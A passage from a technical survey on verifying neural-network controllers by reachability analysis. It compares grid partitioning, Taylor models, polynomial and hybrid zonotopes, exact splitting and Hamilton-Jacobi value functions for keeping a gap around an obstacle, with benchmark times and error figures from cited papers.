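The last two rows show that the best cuts for the network bounds don't have to lie on the decision boundary. Cutting at −0.1 and 0.1, where the neurons switch, makes the bounds exact on all three cells, even though the boundary runs through the center of the middle cell. That cell grows from a width of 0.2 to 2.2 in one step, so it soon needs cutting again.

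### Uniform and simulation-guided cells

The simplest scheme is a uniform grid. Everett and colleagues ran Reach-LP on each cell and took the union of the results. With 16 cells, this reduced the double integrator's error from 1,590 to 34. Running time is proportional to the number of cells. Runs with one, four and 16 cells took 0.017, 0.066 and 0.265 seconds on the double integrator, and 0.11, 0.43 and 1.74 seconds on a quadrotor with six state variables.

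In the double integrator experiment, the avoid set contained every state with a position of 0.35 or more, so the permitted states formed a half-plane, which is convex. The experiment therefore shows that splitting the initial set into cells tightens the reachable sets, but it doesn't test whether splitting leaves a gap around an obstacle.

A uniform grid spends as much time on harmless cells as on difficult ones. Everett and colleagues therefore also tried a greedy scheme that uses simulations to choose the cuts:

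1. Simulate the loop from random starting states, and at each step record the smallest box around the simulated states.
2. Run Reach-LP on the whole initial set.
3. Pick the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the box of simulated states.
4. If that cell's sets lie inside the simulated boxes at every step, leave it alone. Otherwise, cut it in half and run Reach-LP on both halves.
5. Repeat from step 3 until no cell needs cutting or the budget runs out.

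This rule works when the avoid set lies outside the range of the simulated states, but not when an obstacle sits between two groups of robots, because the box around both groups contains the obstacle. A cell's computed set can then cover the obstacle and still lie inside the simulated box, so the algorithm treats the cell as finished. To get a gap between the groups, an analyst would have to change the rule, for example by splitting the cells whose sets overlap the obstacle.

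### ReachLipBnB

A tool can also split cells internally and still return a convex set. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses branch and bound, which repeatedly divides a region and discards the parts that cannot contain the answer. For each face direction, it searches the current set for the smallest value of a linear function of the next state.

The bound for each cell comes from that function's Lipschitz constant L. If the function equals v at the centre of a cell with diameter d, it is at least v − Ld/2 everywhere in the cell. The search discards a cell if this lower bound exceeds a value already found elsewhere. It splits the cells with the lowest bounds along their longest side, and stops when the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance the user chooses.

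The double integrator required 20 such searches, one for each of four directions at each of five steps. A tolerance of 0.1 took about 1,100 branches and 0.99 seconds, while 0.001 took about 8,800 branches and 1.52 seconds. A controller that Entesari and colleagues trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant needed 2,900 branches at the finer tolerance. Controllers with a sharp decision boundary need many branches because L must bound the steepest rate of change anywhere in the set. For the steering law, the next height has L = 11, although it changes at a rate of only 1 outside the strip.

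At the end of each step, the algorithm discards all these cells and keeps only one number per direction. These numbers define a single rectangle, rotated to fit simulated trajectories. A finer tolerance reduces the error from loose network bounds, but with one rectangle per step, the algorithm still can't certify a robot whose possible trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides.

### Contraction-guided splitting

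Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, chose cuts by how fast each cell's box grows. They proved that, without disturbances, the distance between a box's limits and any true trajectory inside it is at most

e^(ct) · W + ℓE · (e^(ct) − 1)/c

after time t. Here W is the distance at the start, E is the largest error in the network bounds, ℓ measures how strongly the command affects the motion, and c is the rate at which boxes expand. If c is negative, the system pulls nearby trajectories together and the first term dies away. If c is positive, both terms grow exponentially. Cutting a cell reduces W, and bounding the network again on the smaller cell reduces E.

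The algorithm runs at the start of each control interval:

1. Bound the network over the cell.
2. Follow the cell's box for a fraction of the interval, and use its growth to estimate its width at the end.
3. If the estimate is above a limit, go back to the start of the interval and halve the cell along every state variable. With n variables, this makes 2ⁿ smaller cells. Repeat the procedure on each.
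4. If the estimate is within the limit, follow the box to the end of the interval.

If a computed set already covers an obstacle, splitting that set only produces pieces that cover parts of the obstacle. The algorithm has to go back to an earlier step, split the set there, and recompute. This lets it split sets that start small and widen later.

Harapanahalli and colleagues compared five schemes on the double integrator, each with a coarse and a fine setting. One was their earlier tool ReachMM, which splits only the initial set and does so uniformly. The area is that of the final computed set.

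| Scheme | Coarse: time, area | Fine: time, area |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid with Reach-LP | 0.212 s, 0.15 | 3.149 s, 0.010 |
| Uniform grid with ReachMM | 0.259 s, 0.15 | 1.466 s, 0.0090 |
| Simulation-guided Reach-LP | 0.913 s, 0.53 | 2.164 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 s, 0.54 | 3.681 s, 0.012 |
| Contraction-guided | 0.079 s, 0.10 | 0.833 s, 0.0075 |

The contraction-guided scheme was the fastest and the tightest at each setting. The simulation-guided scheme produced a much larger final set than either fine uniform grid, probably because it never refines cells inside the simulated box. ReachLipBnB's single rectangle was almost as small as the union from Reach-LP's fine uniform grid. A union therefore has little advantage over one well-placed convex set on this problem, so the comparison provides little evidence about obstacles.

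Their other test was closer to the obstacle problem. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons imitated a controller that avoids a circular obstacle, and drove a simulated vehicle towards the origin. The starting positions filled a square with sides of 0.2, and the headings differed by at most 0.02 radians. Harapanahalli and colleagues reported the volume of a box around the final set, which again measures tightness and would include any gap in the set.

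### Cuts without new network bounds

Bounding the network is usually the slowest part of the computation, so the contraction-guided algorithm lets the user limit how many levels of cuts receive new bounds. Deeper cells reuse the bounds of the larger cell they came from. On the vehicle, allowing new bounds at two levels instead of one reduced the final volume from 1.69 to 0.79 and raised the time from 1.6 to 3.3 seconds.

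Cutting the initial set at a decision boundary helps less if the tool reuses the network bounds from the whole set instead of recomputing them for each cell. Suppose a tool cuts the steering law's initial set at zero but keeps the old bounds, 6p − 2 and 6p + 2. The upper cell's next heights then lie in [−2, 5.5], compared with [0, 1.5] when the bounds are recomputed for that cell. The reused bounds still allow a robot just above the boundary to steer down, so much of the cut's intended benefit is lost.

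The growth test is well suited to finding decision boundaries because nearby robots separate fastest there, so an analyst would not have to know the boundary in advance. However, the allowed depth may be too small. In one double integrator run, Harapanahalli and colleagues allowed ten levels of cuts, which can reduce a cell's width by a factor of 1,024. Inside the steering law's strip, where p(t+1) = 11p(t), a cell grows by a factor of 1,331 in three steps, which is more than ten levels of cuts can offset.

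### Whether cuts must follow the decision boundary

Partitioning the ground robot's initial set requires a perfect split along the learned decision boundary only if the partition has two large cells, one for each side. If that cut misses the boundary, one cell contains robots that go around the obstacle on different sides, and its convex reachable sets cover the obstacle. With more cells, a cell that straddles the boundary can still pass verification. Rober and colleagues dismissed partitioning for this robot, saying it would require a perfect split.

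Suppose the closed loop is Lipschitz continuous, so that two states at distance d lead to next states at most Md apart, with M at least 1. Then any two trajectories that start in a cell of diameter δ are at most Mᵗδ apart at step t. If one of these trajectories stays more than Mᵗδ from the obstacle at every step t up to the horizon, the ball of radius Mᵗδ around it misses the obstacle at each step. The ball is convex and contains all the states reached from the cell, so their convex hull also misses the obstacle, even if some robots that started in the cell have begun to turn left and others right.

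Real tools add relaxation error, but this error also shrinks in proportion to cell size, so the same argument works with a larger constant in place of M. More generally, if a continuous loop is safe over a fixed number of steps from a closed and bounded initial set, and the obstacle is closed, then the reachable states stay a positive distance from the obstacle. A sufficiently fine grid therefore certifies the system, wherever the grid lines fall. The backward computation had already shown that the ground robot is safe, so a fine enough grid would have certified it over the same steps.

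The states on the boundary must be safe. The ground robot meets this condition under the ideal field because a robot on the axis stalls near (−2, 0), one unit in front of the square. The robot whose headings run from −π to π does not meet it, because the network steers it from some states near the axis straight into the obstacle, so no partition can certify that robot. As the analyst refines the partition, the failing cells shrink towards these dangerous states, leaving small regions from which the analyst can simulate a real collision.

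Even splitting the initial set exactly along the axis is not always enough. If a steep ramp replaces the jump in the ideal field, the upper half still includes the robot that stalls. At step 9, the stalled robot is at (−2.07, 0) and the robot that started at (−5, 0.5) is at (1.47, 5.39), and the segment between them passes above the obstacle. By step 12, they are at (−2.01, 0) and (4.47, 6.07), and the segment cuts through the square's upper left corner. Any convex set containing both robots must contain that segment, so using one convex set per step fails over 12 steps even for the upper half alone. The analyst has to separate the robots that stall from those that pass.

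### An estimate of the number of cells

Even when a fine enough grid exists, it may require a lot of computation. The steering law gives a rough estimate of how much splitting is needed, though no one has checked it on a real controller. To keep a cell around the boundary under 0.1 wide after three steps, its starting width must be below 0.1/1,331, or about 0.000075. Starting from a width of 1, that takes 14 halvings. Each further step requires the starting cell to be 11 times narrower, which adds about 3.5 halvings.

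Splitting is much easier with a less abrupt controller. If the law were clip(2p, −1, 1), cells in the strip would triple in width at each step, and the same requirement would allow a starting width of 0.0037, which takes nine halvings to reach.

The ground robot gives a similar figure. If its ramp reaches full strength 0.1 units from the axis, then among starts with p_x = −5, a cell centred on the axis must be no more than about 0.0002 high for its exact convex hull to miss the obstacle for nine steps. The cells in the failed 4 × 4 grid were 0.25 high, more than a thousand times that limit. One grid line ran along the axis, where the ideal field changes direction, so the split may have come close to the learned boundary and still failed. However, the trained network's ramp may be gentler than this, and loose network bounds may have contributed to the failure.

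With one state variable, the amount of computation depends mainly on where the cuts go. A uniform grid with cells of the required width has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells. If the tool halves only the cell that contains the boundary, each cut adds one cell, so 14 cuts leave 15 cells, provided all the others pass without further cuts.

Cutting the set during the analysis also takes little computation in one dimension. Suppose the tool keeps each piece inside the strip 0.1 wide, so that two pieces fill the strip. After one step, these two pieces cover a range 2.2 wide. The tool cuts this range into 22 pieces, and about 20 of them lie outside the strip. The total then grows by about 20 pieces per step instead of elevenfold.

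More state variables remove most of this advantage. In a space with n variables, the decision boundary is usually a surface of dimension n − 1, and the tool has to cover all of it with small cells. If the cells are equally narrow in every direction, 14 rounds of halving leave about 2^(14(n−1)) cells on the boundary:

| State variables | Cells on the boundary | Time at 0.017 seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|
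| 2 | 16,384 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 268 million | 7 weeks |
| 6 | about 10²¹ | out of reach |

The times assume Reach-LP's speed on the five-step double integrator, and each cell would take longer on a larger system. Running the cells in parallel would shorten the wait but would not change how the total computation grows.

These counts can be far too high when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to one variable's axis, because the cells can then be very thin across the boundary and long in the other directions. With four divisions along each of the other five variables, a six-variable system would have 4⁵ = 1,024 cells on the boundary. A contraction-guided tool that halves every variable at each cut would not get this saving. If the boundary is slanted or curved, box-shaped cells must also be short along the boundary to stay thin across it.

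For systems with many variables, Entesari and colleagues suggest dividing the states by whether each uncertain ReLU is active or inactive, instead of cutting them into boxes. The resulting pieces have slanted faces that follow the network's structure, and the network is affine on each piece. The number of pieces then depends on the neurons, and Entesari and colleagues note that this method also becomes inefficient for large networks.

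## Non-convex set representations

Splitting produces many convex sets that can leave a gap around an obstacle. A tool can also store all the reachable states in one non-convex set. For the ground robot, such a set could follow the C-shaped band and leave the square obstacle in the opening. The tool must obtain this shape when it propagates the initial set through the network and the dynamics, and its collision test must not replace the result with a convex set.

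### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a given box. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses Taylor models to enclose the state at a later time as a function of the starting state x₀. The computed reachable set is the union of p(x₀) + I over all x₀ in the initial set.

To pass a Taylor model through a layer of the network, the tool applies the layer's weights, replaces each activation function with a polynomial and an error interval, and substitutes the weighted input polynomial into the activation polynomial. It moves terms whose degree is too high into the error interval. The command is then also a polynomial in x₀ plus an error, so the tool can combine it with the state without losing track of how both depend on x₀.

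Taylor expansion needs derivatives, and the ReLU has none at zero. The tool Verisig 2.0 therefore handles only differentiable activation functions. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, turned to Bernstein polynomials, which need only a continuous function. On an interval [a, b], with s = (x − a)/(b − a), the Bernstein polynomial of degree k is

B(x) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · sⁱ · (1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

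where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. It is a weighted average of the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points. For a ReLU that switches in the interval, Wang and colleagues prove that B never lies below the ReLU and exceeds it most at zero. The error interval therefore needs a width of B(0).

Over the range from −r to r, this width is r/2 for degree 1, r/4 for degree 2, 0.12r for degree 10 and 0.04r for degree 100. It shrinks as the inverse square root of the degree, so halving it takes about four times the degree.

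The table shows the formula applied to both neurons of the steering law π(p) = clip(10p, −1, 1), for heights from −0.5 to 0.5 and without control limits. The true next heights range from −1.5 to 1.5, and the true command at p = 0.25 is 1.

| Degree | Error in the command | Computed next heights | Lowest command allowed at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.40 | [−3.90, 3.90] | −1.90 |
| 2 | ±1.44 | [−2.94, 2.94] | −0.94 |
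| 4 | ±1.04 | [−2.54, 2.54] | −0.35 |
| 8 | ±0.70 | [−2.20, 2.20] | 0.16 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | [−1.70, 1.70] | 0.80 |

At degree 2, the curved terms of the two neurons cancel, leaving the straight line 2p. This line doesn't follow the steep part of the control law, so the error interval has to cover the difference. CROWN's affine bounds give a wider range of next heights, [−5.5, 5.5], but they exclude commands below −0.5 at p = 0.25, which the Taylor models of degree 1 and 2 allow.

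A closer fit to one neuron doesn't always make the final error smaller. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomial approximations of a sigmoid neuron. When each is substituted into the rest of the calculation, the one with the narrower error interval produces a final interval nearly twice as wide as the other's. POLAR-Express therefore computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation and chooses between them after the substitution. It also delays enclosing some errors in boxes, which reduces the wrapping effect between layers.

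### Polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, added a related representation to the tool CORA. An ordinary zonotope adds multiples of fixed vectors to a centre. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the multipliers:

c + Σ (α₁^e₁ᵢ · α₂^e₂ᵢ · …) gᵢ + Σ βⱼ hⱼ, with every α and β between −1 and 1.

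The exponents are whole numbers, and c, gᵢ and hⱼ are fixed vectors. Each β appears in only one term, but an α can appear in several, and this sharing makes the set curved.

One factor is enough to draw the ground robot's C. The curve

(−2.23 + 1.74α², 4.55α)

has its back at (−2.23, 0) and its tips at (−0.49, ±4.55). It passes within 0.1 of the positions listed earlier for the ideal field at step 7, and it stays more than one unit from the square. A few β terms would thicken it into a band.

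A polynomial zonotope can also have a hole. As α goes from −1 to 1, the curve (α², α³ − α) starts at (1, 0), passes through the origin and returns to (1, 0), enclosing an empty region. But neither a polynomial zonotope nor a Taylor model can be disconnected, because each is the continuous image of a box. This does not limit verification of a continuous control loop from a connected initial set, because the true reachable set is also connected.

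At each neuron that may switch, Kochdumper and colleagues replace the ReLU with a quadratic. For an input between l and u, one of their choices is

u(x − l)²/(u − l)².

The method calculates the largest and smallest differences between this curve and the ReLU and adds the resulting interval to the set as β terms. The curve is the same as the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial when the input range is symmetric about zero. Its advantage over a straight band is smaller on asymmetric ranges. From −1 to 4, for example, its error interval is 0.72 wide, against 0.80 for the best straight band.

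In a test on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons, the non-convex sets followed the bends in the exact output set, while zonotopes and relaxed star sets gave convex shapes. These networks had random weights and no feedback, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on a controller trained to switch sharply between left and right.

### Following a near-jump

A polynomial can describe the C, but a tool may not be able to find it. The variable in the formula for the curve, α, is a position along the C, whereas the variable in a Taylor model is the starting state, and nearly all starting states end up close to the two tips.

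If the jump in the ideal field is replaced by a ramp that reaches full strength 0.1 units from the axis, a robot that starts at (−5, 0.01) is at height 3.29 after seven steps, and one that starts at (−5, −0.01) is at −3.29. Two robots that start 0.02 apart therefore end up 6.58 apart in height. For all starting heights from −0.5 to 0.5, the height at step 7 stays between −4.55 and 4.55.

An inequality that is also due to Bernstein limits how steep a polynomial can be. In the middle of an interval of length 1, the slope of a polynomial of degree n is at most 2n times its largest absolute value. Suppose the polynomial stays within E of the true height at every start. Its largest absolute value is then at most 4.55 + E, and it has to rise by at least 6.58 − 2E over the distance of 0.02. Together these give

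6.58 − 2E ≤ 0.04n(4.55 + E).

E is at least 3.0 for a quadratic and at least 2.0 for a polynomial of degree 10. The obstacle is only two units high, so an error interval of this size would probably cover it. Only about one start in 40,000 is still within one unit of the axis at step 7. The same calculation on that narrower strip shows that an error below 0.5 requires a degree of roughly 4,000.

These are lower limits for any method that describes the height at step 7 with one polynomial in the starting state, even with the best coefficients. A gentler ramp would reduce them. The trained network's ramp is unknown, so these limits don't prove that POLAR-Express or CORA would fail on that robot.

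Polynomial zonotopes can partly avoid this limitation, because substituting one quadratic into another doubles the degree. With two hidden layers, the degree could reach 4⁷ = 16,384 after seven steps. But each substitution adds terms, and Kochdumper and colleagues recommend simplifying the set after each layer in deep networks. Each quadratic fit to a switching neuron also adds an error interval, which later steps enlarge.

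Shrinking the initial set helps because a polynomial fits a short piece of the ramp much better than the whole ramp. Curved sets can be used with larger cells than convex sets, but the cells around the decision boundary must still be small.

### Testing a curved set for collisions

The collision test can undo the benefit of a curved set. Kochdumper and colleagues consider finding exact bounds on a polynomial zonotope for every neuron too computationally demanding, so within the network they enclose it in an interval for each coordinate. If a tool used the same enclosure for the collision test, the C at step 7 would become a box that spans −2.23 to −0.49 horizontally and −4.55 to 4.55 vertically and overlaps the square.

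Cutting the range of α first avoids this:

| Range of α | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −1.80 to −0.49 | −4.55 to −2.28 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −2.23 to −1.80 | −2.28 to 2.28 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1.80 to −0.49 | 2.28 to 4.55 |

All three boxes miss the obstacle. These cuts take almost no time because they divide a set that the tool has already computed, without another pass through the network. They work only if the computed set itself misses the obstacle. The number of cuts can grow exponentially with the number of factors.

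Kochdumper and colleagues report short computing times for their method, which uses polynomial zonotopes. On a unicycle model controlled by a network of 500 neurons, it took 3 seconds, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. On an aircraft model with 12 state variables, it took 7 seconds and JuliaReach took 29, while Sherlock failed. But their method failed on one two-variable problem that POLAR solved in 3 seconds. The times for the other tools come from earlier publications and were measured on different computers.

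Wang and colleagues later compared POLAR-Express with six tools, including CORA, and reported that it was the most efficient and the tightest. Tool developers ran both comparisons. Benchmarks that can be verified just by computing tighter sets also don't test whether a tool keeps a gap around an obstacle.

### Unions from exact splitting

A ReLU network is affine wherever no neuron switches, so a tool can split the set at each switch instead of fitting a polynomial to the network. NNV does this with star sets. Each point in a star set is a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, where the multipliers satisfy linear inequalities. If a neuron's input z can be positive or negative, NNV makes two copies of the set, adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one and z ≤ 0 to the other, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second copy. If the dynamics are linear, NNV can then compute the image of each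 copy exactly.

The result is a union of convex pieces. This union can bend, contain a hole or have disconnected parts, and it adds no false transitions. Testing it for collisions takes one linear program per piece.

The steering law splits the starting heights from −0.5 to 0.5 into three pieces, with cuts at −0.1 and 0.1. After one step, the middle piece covers [−1.1, 1.1] and is the only one that needs cutting again. There are 2t + 1 pieces after t steps, so 19 after nine. In principle, two neurons could double the number of pieces twice per step, giving 4⁹ = 262,144 after nine steps.

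Small state spaces often produce far fewer pieces than the 2ᵛ that v neurons allow in a single pass through the network. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* reports that a network with two inputs and 40 neurons had 829 pieces out of about a trillion possible combinations. A double-integrator controller with 12 neurons produced only eight sequences of active and inactive neurons over five steps from a small initial box.

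Larger inputs and networks are harder to verify. Another exact tool, reachable polyhedral marching (RPM), enumerates the regions on which a network is affine. Kochdumper and colleagues report that RPM completed two of five checks of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, taking 34 and 41 seconds, and failed on the other three. Polynomial zonotopes, combined with splitting of the input set, completed all five in under half a second each. These checks involve a single pass through the network, so they don't include the growth over time steps.

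According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early exact methods for closed loops limited the number of pieces by merging them into convex hulls or boxes. For the ground robot, merging the two arms of the C would bring back the false alarm. A tool could merge only pieces whose joint hull misses the obstacle, but it would also have to check that the extra states in that hull don't lead to a collision later.

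### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores such a union in a single formula. It consists of the points

c + Gξ + Hb, where Aξ + Bb = d,

with each entry of ξ between −1 and 1 and each entry of b equal to −1 or 1. The matrices G, H, A and B and the vectors c and d are fixed. Without b, the formula describes a constrained zonotope, which is convex. Each choice of b gives one such convex piece, so k binary variables describe up to 2ᵏ pieces.

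The robots at the tips of the C give a two-piece example. Suppose each position is uncertain by 0.3 in both directions. The set is then

(−0.49 + 0.3ξ₁, 0.3ξ₂ + 4.55b).

With b = 1 the set is a small box above the obstacle, and with b = −1 it is a small box below it. A collision requires a vertical position between −1 and 1, but the formula gives at least 4.25 in absolute value, so no collision is possible. If b could take any value between −1 and 1, b = 0 would put a box inside the obstacle.

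To represent a single ReLU over [−a, a], the 2023 construction starts with the parallelogram whose corners are (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). The ReLU's graph is two of its sides, which meet at the origin. Two shifted copies each touch the original along only one of these sides, and a binary variable chooses between the copies. The intersection of the original with the union of the copies is exactly the graph, and representing it takes four continuous variables, one binary variable and two equations.

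Connecting the neurons gives a hybrid zonotope F that contains every pair of a state and the network's command for it. One time step then works as follows:

1. Keep the pairs in F whose state lies in the current reachable set.
2. Apply the linear dynamics to each remaining pair.

No step over-approximates the set, and each command stays paired with its state. The reachable set is therefore exact for every ReLU network with linear dynamics, as long as the initial set is a hybrid zonotope and a is large enough. F stays the same when the initial set changes.

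Each step adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations per neuron, plus one equation per state variable. For the ground robot over nine steps, the total is 180 binary variables, 722 continuous variables (including two for the initial box) and 558 equations. Checking the whole run with one mixed-integer program uses the same number of binary variables.

The earlier construction by Zhang and Xu is also exact, but it splits the set at each switching neuron and then takes the union of the pieces. In the worst case, the number of binary variables grows like 2ᵛ − 1 for v neurons, or about a million for the ground robot's network. However, replacing the binary variables with continuous ones gives exactly the convex hull of the reachable set, whereas other hybrid zonotopes may give a looser set. The tightness of this relaxation affects computing time because mixed-integer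 solvers usually start from it.

Zhang and Xu also propose replacing some of the binary variables to keep the set small. This is risky around an obstacle because a replaced variable may be the one that separates left from right.

### The mixed-integer collision test

Zhang and Xu check whether a hybrid zonotope overlaps an obstacle by requiring a point in one to equal a point in the other. A mixed-integer program then minimizes the largest absolute value among the continuous variables. The sets overlap exactly when this minimum is at most 1, so the test raises no false alarms. It also works for non-convex obstacles.

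The program is NP-hard in general. It resembles the earlier check for whether any starting state leads to a collision, but the tool can store the set and reuse it for several obstacles. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) uses the same representation to work backward from the states to avoid.

Zhang and Xu tested their method on a double integrator over two steps. The initial set was two boxes 0.1 apart. They measured error by comparing the size of each computed set with that of the exact set.

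| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | 0 |
| Separate constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
| Reach-LP | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP with splitting | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

Checking the sets against a star-shaped unsafe region took another 0.016 seconds. On this small problem, the exact set took less computation than a tight convex approximation. But a two-step example is weak evidence about longer horizons, where the number of binary variables grows and the solver may slow down sharply. Zhang and Xu's other example, a vehicle model with four state variables, covers only one step. Neither example has a robot whose possible paths pass an obstacle on both sides.

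Exactness also requires linear dynamics. For nonlinear dynamics, Zhang and Xu suggest using piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, as OVERT does. This brings back some over-approximation but can still preserve a gap in the reachable set.

### Exact propagation with polynomial constraints

Polynomial zonotopes can also be disconnected if their factors must satisfy equations. For example, the equation α² = 1 leaves only α = −1 and α = 1. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) use such constrained polynomial zonotopes in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* for systems whose dynamics they infer from measurements. They multiply a set of possible models by a set of possible states without enclosing the product in a larger set, which preserves non-convex shapes.

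This work doesn't yet apply directly to neural feedback loops because it allows any control input in a given set, whereas a neural controller computes the input from the state. "Exact" describes only the set operations. The computed reachable set can still be larger than the true one because the inferred set of models includes more than the real system.

A ReLU could fit the framework in principle, because y = max(0, z) is equivalent to y(y − z) = 0 with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. But the collision test would then have to solve a system of polynomial equations for all the neurons, which would still involve the difficult problem of deciding which neurons are active.

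### Value functions on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability stores a number for each state instead of a geometric set. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the obstacle, with a negative sign inside it. For a loop with discrete steps and horizon T, the calculation is

V(x, T) = l(x), and V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(f(x, π(x)), t+1) ).

V(x, 0) is then the robot's closest approach to the obstacle when it starts from x. Starting states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0 lead to a collision, and all others are safe. These two regions can have any shape, including holes and separate pieces. The collision test depends only on the sign of V over the initial set, so the calculation doesn't include the space between two groups of robots.

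In continuous time, V solves a differential equation, and tools approximate that solution on a grid. They still have to bound the network's output, but only over the states close to each grid point. A strict proof also needs a margin for the numerical error.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a tool of this kind, RoVer-CoRe, and tests it on a simulated rover that steers around obstacles with an imperfect estimate of its position. At each grid point, a variant of CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for any estimate within the error, and the tool assumes the worst command within those bounds.

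If position errors keep the rover from telling which side of a decision boundary it is on, it may really alternate between left and right. Some commands that look like false transitions in a loop with perfect information are therefore possible, and the states in front of the obstacle may be unsafe. When Lin and colleagues simulated a conventional controller with random errors, 10,000 runs from every grid state missed many unsafe states that the value function had found.

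### The comparison with NNV

Lin and colleagues also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV and found that NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. The rover moves at 1 m/s towards a goal, with one round obstacle of radius 1 m directly in its path. The rover's network has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, and its estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5 m in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading.

Each tool flags a set of starting states as potentially unsafe, and the ratio compares the volumes of these sets over position and heading. Lin and colleagues obtained NNV's set by running the dynamics backward in time from the obstacle. They cut the obstacle into 100 slices by heading and, following NNV's documentation, enclosed each slice's set in a box after every step.

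| Horizon (seconds) | NNV volume (m²·rad) | RoVer-CoRe volume (m²·rad) | Published ratio | Ratio without the obstacle's own volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9 | 27.4 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 94.9 | 39.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 162.2 | 58.1 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 260.9 | 82.8 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 365.3 | 115.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

They attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect. But both sets include the obstacle by definition, and its volume is π · 1² · 2π, or 19.7. When that volume is left out, as in the last column, the ratio falls from about 4.1 to 3.6. NNV's sets are clearly larger, but the trend in the published ratio doesn't show that the relative error accumulates.

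Without the boxes, NNV's ratio at one second fell only from 2.38 to 2.04, and the number of pieces made longer horizons impractical. Most of the excess at one second therefore came from other sources, such as the bounds on the network or the dynamics. The experiment measures the total looseness of one tool's settings on sets computed backward from an obstacle, so it doesn't show how often a convex forward set causes a false alarm between two groups of trajectories.

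The full NNV run took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, 17 for the network bounds and 10 for the value function. That speed depends on the rover having only three state variables. A grid with 100 points along each axis has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six.

### The price of keeping the gap

Hybrid zonotopes, value functions and unions of sets from exact splitting avoid the false alarm that occurs when trajectories pass on both sides of an obstacle and a convex set covers the obstacle between them. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes avoid it only if their error terms stay smaller than the clearance around the obstacle, which is hardest to achieve where the controller switches sharply.

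| Representation | Possible shapes | Collision test | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convex set | No bends, holes or gaps | One linear program | Fills the space between groups |
| Taylor model or polynomial zonotope | Bends and holes, but one piece | Cut the set and enclose each part | Error terms at a sharp boundary |
| Union from exact splitting | Any flat-sided shape | One linear program per piece | Up to 2ᵛ pieces per pass |
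| Hybrid zonotope | Any flat-sided shape | One mixed-integer program per step | One binary variable per neuron and step |
| Value function on a grid | Any shape the grid resolves | Sign of V over the initial set | Grid points multiply with each state variable |

The ground robot has two state variables, linear dynamics and a 20-neuron controller, so all three methods that keep the gap are plausible for it. A grid with 100 points per axis would have only 10,000 points.

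Hu and colleagues tested Reach-SDP on a six-variable quadrotor. A grid at the same resolution would need a trillion points for this system, or four terabytes at four bytes each. A hybrid zonotope for the controller's 64 neurons over ten steps would have 640 binary variables. It would fit easily in memory, and the solver may finish quickly if few neurons switch, but in the worst case it won't finish in any reasonable time.

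## Computing backward from the obstacle

A value function on a grid is computed backward in time, from the obstacle to the states that lead into it. Tools that store sets can work in the same direction. The backprojection set P(t) holds every state from which the given controller leads into the avoid set A after t steps:

P(0) = A, and P(t) = { x : f(x, π(x)) is in P(t−1) }.

The loop is safe over N steps if none of the sets from P(0) to P(N) contains a starting state.

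### Why exact sets give the same answer

With exact sets, the forward and backward checks always give the same result. The forward reachable set R(t) overlaps the obstacle exactly when some initial state leads to a collision at step t. That is also when the initial set overlaps P(t), the set of states from which the robot is inside the obstacle t steps later. The steps can also be split between the two calculations. For any F and B that add up to t, R(F) overlaps P(B) exactly when some initial state leads to a collision at step t.

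Hybrid zonotopes, which represent a union of polytopes in one formula, make exact forward and backward checks possible for systems with linear dynamics and ReLU network controllers. Zhang and Xu gave a necessary and sufficient safety test for the forward sets, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* gives one for the backward sets. For the ground robot over nine steps, the backward test would need 180 binary variables, as many as the forward test.

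Any advantage of one direction must therefore come from the approximations. Switching direction is relatively simple for systems without a neural network, according to Rober and colleagues, who cite Ian Mitchell's 2007 comparison of forward and backward reachability. Akinwande and colleagues cite the same work to distinguish methods that store values on a grid, which suit backward analysis, from methods that follow sets of trajectories, which do not naturally suit it. Most tools for neural feedback loops follow sets of trajectories.

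### A smaller set to enclose

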